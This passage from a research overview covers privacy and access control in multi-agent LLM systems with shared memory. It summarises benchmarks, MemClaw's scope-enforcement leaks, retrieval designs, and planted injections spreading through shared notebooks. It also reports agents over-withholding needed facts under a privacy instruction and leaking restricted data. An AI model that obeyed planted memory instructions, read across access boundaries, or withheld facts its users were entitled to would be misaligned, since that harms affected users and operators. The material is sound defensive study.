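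The operator could then compare L with the size of each secret and how long it stays valuable. If an exit leaks at most 2 bits a day, a 128-bit key that changes every week is fairly safe, since an attacker would recover at most 14 bits. The same exit could reveal within a day whether the firm's balance is too low to pay its suppliers, because the answer is a single bit. To protect that answer, the owner has to keep the bank file away from whatever decides when to write to them.

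## What happens when agents must share data?

Keeping the bank file away from the assistant that writes to suppliers protects the balance, but someone still has to tell suppliers that their invoices don't match. Many ordinary tasks need data to cross a boundary like this. When agents divide a task, one needs what another has found, and an assistant for a whole office has to combine facts that different colleagues hold. Memory, too, is worth keeping only if an agent reuses it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that stored experience lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt to its user without retraining.

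A no-sharing default stops agents from exchanging data until someone makes an exception, and every exception creates an object that more than one party can reach. Suppose an accountant lets two clients' assistants share a notebook about suppliers, because the clients have some suppliers in common. If one assistant works out that a supplier bills in a foreign currency, the other can look it up. But one client's bank balance, or an instruction planted in one client's invoice, can also reach the other client's assistant as an ordinary note, which separate workspaces had prevented.

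Attackers already use places where many agents read the same text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a risk assessment that documented 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Data can also spread through a shared object without an attacker.

### Shared memory in a team

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 scenarios in which a group of coworkers shares one system of agents. In one, Maya has to schedule a meeting that Eli must attend. Eli's private notes mention a legal consultation on Monday and an oncology appointment on Tuesday. Maya needs to know that Eli is busy at those times, but not why.

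Each fact in a scenario has a label for whether the task needs it and a list of the users who may know it. A visibility violation occurs when a fact reaches a user who isn't on its list, or a memory store that such a user's agents can read. Completeness is the share of needed facts that the agents gather. Every task has a solution that causes no violation, and nobody in the scenarios is malicious.

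To compare types of memory, the researchers gave each user an agent and routed all messages through a coordinator. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a strong instruction to protect privacy. Every agent could read and write everything in the shared store. Hybrid memory also gave each agent a private store.

| Memory | Completeness (%) | Visibility violations (% of restricted facts) | Messages between agents per run |
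|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Private | 54.3 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| Shared | 66.4 | 34.8 | 5.7 |
| Hybrid | 65.5 | 36.5 | 6.1 |

Compared with no memory, hybrid memory raised completeness by 6.6 percentage points and more than tripled visibility violations. The agents sent half as many messages because they could look facts up instead of asking, which reduced the restricted data they received through conversation. But 35.8% of restricted facts ended up in the shared store, even though each agent also had a private store.

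These percentages measure exposure more than disclosure. A fact counts as a violation if it reached the shared store in any of three runs, even if no agent read it. The results may also understate the benefit, because the memory lasted for only one task and the agents could not reuse anything later.

Only the instruction in the prompt protected the shared store. In a smaller test with 36 scenarios, adding the strong privacy instruction to agents with hybrid memory reduced the share of restricted facts they exposed from 54.7% to 40.6%. Completeness also fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, which means the agents withheld many facts that the task needed.

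### Scopes that a service failed to enforce

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own commercial memory service, MemClaw, which does have access rules. Each entry's scope can be a single agent, a group of agents called a fleet, or everyone in the customer's account.

The researchers created four fleets of six agents in one account. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for each of the eight secrets. Of these 192 searches, 28 should have found the secret and 164 should have found nothing. Semantic search, which ranks entries by similarity of meaning, returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden searches (43.9%). It also missed the secret in 4 of the 28 permitted searches (14.3%), because a permitted entry can rank too low to appear in the results.

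Only 20 of the forbidden searches came from inside the secret's own fleet, so at least 52 of the 72 leaks crossed from one fleet to another. The searches used an account-wide key that didn't identify the requesting agent. The caller supplied the fleet as a search option, and the service applied this filter alongside the similarity ranking, so the fleet boundary depended on a search setting instead of a check on the caller's identity. Margalit and colleagues don't establish exactly why the filter let so many entries through. In a separate test on the same service, none of 80 searches from other fleets returned the target facts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

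A second leak has a clearer cause. An agent can also fetch an entry directly if it has the entry's identifier. When the request used a key tied to one agent, the service identified the agent correctly, but the code that fetched the entry checked only the customer account. An agent with a low trust level could therefore read another fleet's entry. The developers added the missing check the next day, and all 36 forbidden reads in a new test then failed. They do not report repeating the search test.

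Both leaks violated Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. The service had a policy about fleets, but at least one route to the data bypassed it.

### Usefulness, access and forgetting together

An assistant shared by many people must answer those entitled to an answer, refuse those who aren't, and stop using information that someone has asked it to delete. *GATEMEM* (2026) tests all three with 91 conversations in medical, office, education and household settings. The conversations average 223 turns, and the benchmark interrupts them with 2,218 questions from different participants.

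Let U be the share of legitimate questions the assistant answers properly, A its rate of access violations and F its rate of failures to forget. The overall score is

U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

An assistant that answers everyone scores poorly, and so does one that refuses everyone. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, three of the methods gave these results:

| Setting | Method | U (%) | A (%) | F (%) | Score (%) |
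|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Whole history in the prompt | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| Medical | Retrieval of relevant passages | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Medical | Retrieval with access information | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| Office | Whole history in the prompt | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Office | Retrieval of relevant passages | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Office | Retrieval with access information | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |

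None of the seven methods and six models did well on all three measures in every setting. Putting the whole history in the prompt gives the model the evidence it needs to answer legitimate questions, but also everything the person asking must not learn, so only the model's judgement prevents a leak.

The third method adds the requester's identity and the access rules to the retrieval step. It reduced violations in both settings, but in the medical one the assistant answered only slightly more than a third of legitimate questions. *GATEMEM* describes the method as partly filtering by access data and partly making the rules more prominent to the model, with no dedicated mechanism to enforce them, so the result is weak evidence of how many legitimate questions would go unanswered under real enforcement.

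Many of the hard cases involve people who are entitled to only some of the information, such as a relative who is allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results. In one example with a weaker model, a relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or sexual health. Two memory systems marked their answers as redacted but still revealed the type of chart. The violation rate somewhat overstates the leaks because it includes some answers that disclosed nothing but were the wrong type of response.

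### Sharing a summary instead of the record

Agents can share less by passing on a conclusion without the record it came from. Maya's agent could receive "Eli is unavailable on Tuesday from 10 to 11" instead of the note about the oncology appointment.

Gupta and colleagues tested this idea in scenarios about assigning work tickets, with a single agent that had access to everything. When they gave the agent a version of each needed fact without its private detail, the share of inappropriate facts it passed on fell from 18.0% to 4.9%, and completeness barely changed. Warning the agent that the details were sensitive lowered the share only to 16.5%. But the researchers knew the whole task when they wrote the safe versions. In ordinary use, someone would have to predict what later tasks will need, and if they predicted wrong, the agent would lack a detail it needed.

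Software can also remove private details after an agent has gathered facts. A filter called PrivacyChecker reduced the share of inappropriate facts in the agent's output from 24.8% to about 6%, but completeness fell from 97.0% to 77.9%. The filter relies on a model's judgement and often removes facts the task needs.

A summary can combine data from people who aren't allowed to see each other's data. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applies the rule for labels that list readers, so only people allowed to see every source can see the summary. If the accountant's assistant compares the two clients' shipping costs, only the accountant can see the comparison. Where the sources can stay separate, the system writes one summary for each audience, so each client can still see its own costs. This protects the figures, but a summary with many sources may end up with hardly any readers,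 which is another form of label creep.

### Access rules on each memory entry

Liu's system keeps all memories in one store and attaches an access rule to each. It extends the audience rule, under which an assistant may recall a fact only if everyone now present was there when it recorded the fact. In the new version, the principal can also grant access to a particular fact. An item m may enter the prompt for conversation C if it is still current and

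V(C) ⊆ A for some A in AuthSets(m)

V(C) is the set of people present, and AuthSets(m) contains the item's original audience and any audiences granted later. In the earlier example, an accountant told each client separately that the office would close on Friday. With a grant, the accountant can make either note available to a conversation with both clients.

The system never merges these audiences. If a fact is open to the accountant and the owner, and separately to the accountant and the other client, it stays out of a conversation among all three until someone grants access to that group. A summary doesn't inherit grants from its sources, so permission to share a fact doesn't cover anything the assistant later derives from it.

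The order in which a system filters and ranks its memory entries affects how useful the memory is. If the system ranks all entries by relevance, takes the top 20 and then removes the forbidden ones, forbidden entries may fill most of those 20 places, leaving out permitted entries that would have helped. Liu's system removes forbidden entries before it ranks the rest, so they can't take up any places.

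Liu tested two versions of the system on 10,000 synthetic histories involving several people. None of their 200,000 prompts contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% of prompts from retrieval without access rules. The versions with access rules also found more of the relevant permitted evidence, because facts about other people no longer crowded it out. Their recall among the top five results was 0.30 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

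As in Liu's earlier test, the design itself rules out forbidden items, but it doesn't guarantee better recall, so the recall result is more informative. It shows that access rules need not make a shared memory worse at finding permitted facts. Liu didn't test whether agents complete more tasks with such a memory. A false note can also still mislead everyone allowed to read it.

Some designs therefore also check what an entry contains. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) scores the risk of each entry when an agent writes it or proposes sharing it with the whole team. A broker then stops other agents from reusing entries that are out of scope or no longer active. The scores depend on thresholds, so a harmless-looking false note could still pass. Zou and colleagues label recalled memories as data that agents must not treat as instructions. This label can't stop a model from following the text, for the reasons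 David C gives about untrusted passages in general.

### Withdrawing a shared fact

When several agents can use the same fact, someone may need to correct or withdraw it for all of them. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested how five memory systems handle this. They stored an outdated policy, such as a rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release, alongside the stricter policy that replaced it. They then asked an ordinary question and checked which policy the system returned and whether an agent acted on it.

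None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, and one recorded it but didn't show it to the application. Others showed that the policy was withdrawn but returned it anyway. Two systems returned both the old and new policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. If the accountant's shared notebook behaved like this, an assistant could pay a false account after someone had corrected the note.

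MemClaw might not even store the correction, because it rejects new entries that nearly duplicate existing ones, and two sentences that give different account numbers for the same supplier are almost identical. In Margalit and colleagues' test of contradictory facts, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 entries, partly because the test sentences were repetitive. In the 90 cases where it accepted both conflicting entries, it always marked the older one as outdated.

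Withdrawing a fact should also withdraw any conclusions that agents have drawn from it. Liu's system therefore withholds an item if any of its direct or indirect sources is no longer current, which requires a complete record of where each item came from. Using MemClaw's records, the researchers traced all 50 of their four-step chains of entries back to the right writers.

### Whether a flow fits its setting

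An access rule sets who may learn a fact, but a person who is allowed to know something may have no good reason to receive it in a particular task. Eli's contact in human resources may be allowed to know about the oncology appointment, but if the same person asks an agent to assign work tickets, the agent should not mention the appointment in its answer.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, addresses this difference. Under the theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns and why it is sent. PiSAs bases its two labels, one for the purpose and one for the recipient, on this theory. Liu's audience rule covers only the recipient.

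The theory is harder to enforce than an access list because people don't fully agree on the norms. Human annotators who checked the labels from Gupta and colleagues agreed with 86.5% of those about purpose and 80.6% of those about who may know a fact. A designer can write fixed rules for clear cases, such as letting relatives know appointment times but not test results, while the remaining cases need a judge, which may be wrong.

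Models overshare mostly when a fact seems useful. In the single-agent tests, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, compared with 35.7% of private details attached to a needed fact and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. A filter that searches for obviously personal information would therefore miss most of these disclosures.

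### Sharing between organisations

Data sharing is harder to control when the agents belong to different organisations. In an August 2026 analysis for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents deal with unknown parties on the open internet.

One monitor can in principle cover every agent within a single organisation, but when agents share data across organisations, each organisation controls and records only its own side of the exchange. Once an agent has sent customer data to a partner, its organisation can't take the data back or control what the partner's agents do with it. The customer's consent or a duty of confidentiality may have limited the data to its original use.

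Reid and colleagues list several controls for the sending organisation. It can give its agent a separate context for each partner, so one partner's data can't enter a message to another. It can filter outgoing messages for data it isn't allowed to share. The agent can also work with placeholders instead of private values, as in GAAP, unless the model has to reason about the values themselves.

Other controls require organisations to cooperate. They need a common way to verify which organisation an agent acts for, and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each organisation signs the records of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organisation to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true. Partners also have to agree on what terms mean, since one agent may use "authorised" to mean that its principal has approved a payment, while another uses it to mean that the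 bank has cleared the payment.

The analysis draws on published research and conversations with industry but doesn't measure how well these controls work. Reid and colleagues found that organisations still rarely design agents to coordinate. Agents more often interact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code.

### Sharing or missing enforcement

These results could mean that sharing data inevitably breaks isolation, because agents that can use each other's data will also spread it. They could also mean that the systems tested relied on a model to apply the access rules or failed to enforce them.

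Most of the measured leaks fit the second explanation. The shared store in PiSAs had no access control, and the methods in *GATEMEM* relied on the model to apply the rules. MemClaw had rules, but its code for direct reads didn't apply them to individual agents. The resulting leaks stopped once it did. Liu's system shares one store among many people and keeps forbidden items out of every prompt.

The first explanation could still be partly right. In PiSAs, agents with shared memory may have gathered more of the facts they needed because they could read entries they shouldn't have had access to. If so, a monitor would remove much of the benefit along with the leaks. Liu's results don't rule this out, because they measure whether a system finds permitted facts, not whether a team can finish its work using only those facts.

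An experiment could separate the two explanations by running the PiSAs scenarios with the same model and three types of memory:

- private memory;
- hybrid memory with a privacy instruction, as in the original test;
- hybrid memory with a monitor that checks each fact's list of permitted users before any agent reads it.

The monitor would also have to check messages between agents, or data could leak through them instead. With correct lists and complete checking, it would prevent visibility violations, so the main thing to measure would be completeness. If completeness stayed near 65%, that would mean the problem was missing enforcement. If it fell to about 54%, the level with private memory, that would mean the benefit of sharing had depended on access that the rules forbid.

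A further version should have software assign the lists of permitted users, because an ordinary operator won't have lists that researchers wrote and checked. The memory should persist across several tasks so that the test includes the benefits of reuse. Some runs should contain false notes from an attacker, because a monitor that checks only who may read a note can't stop a false one from misleading its permitted readers.
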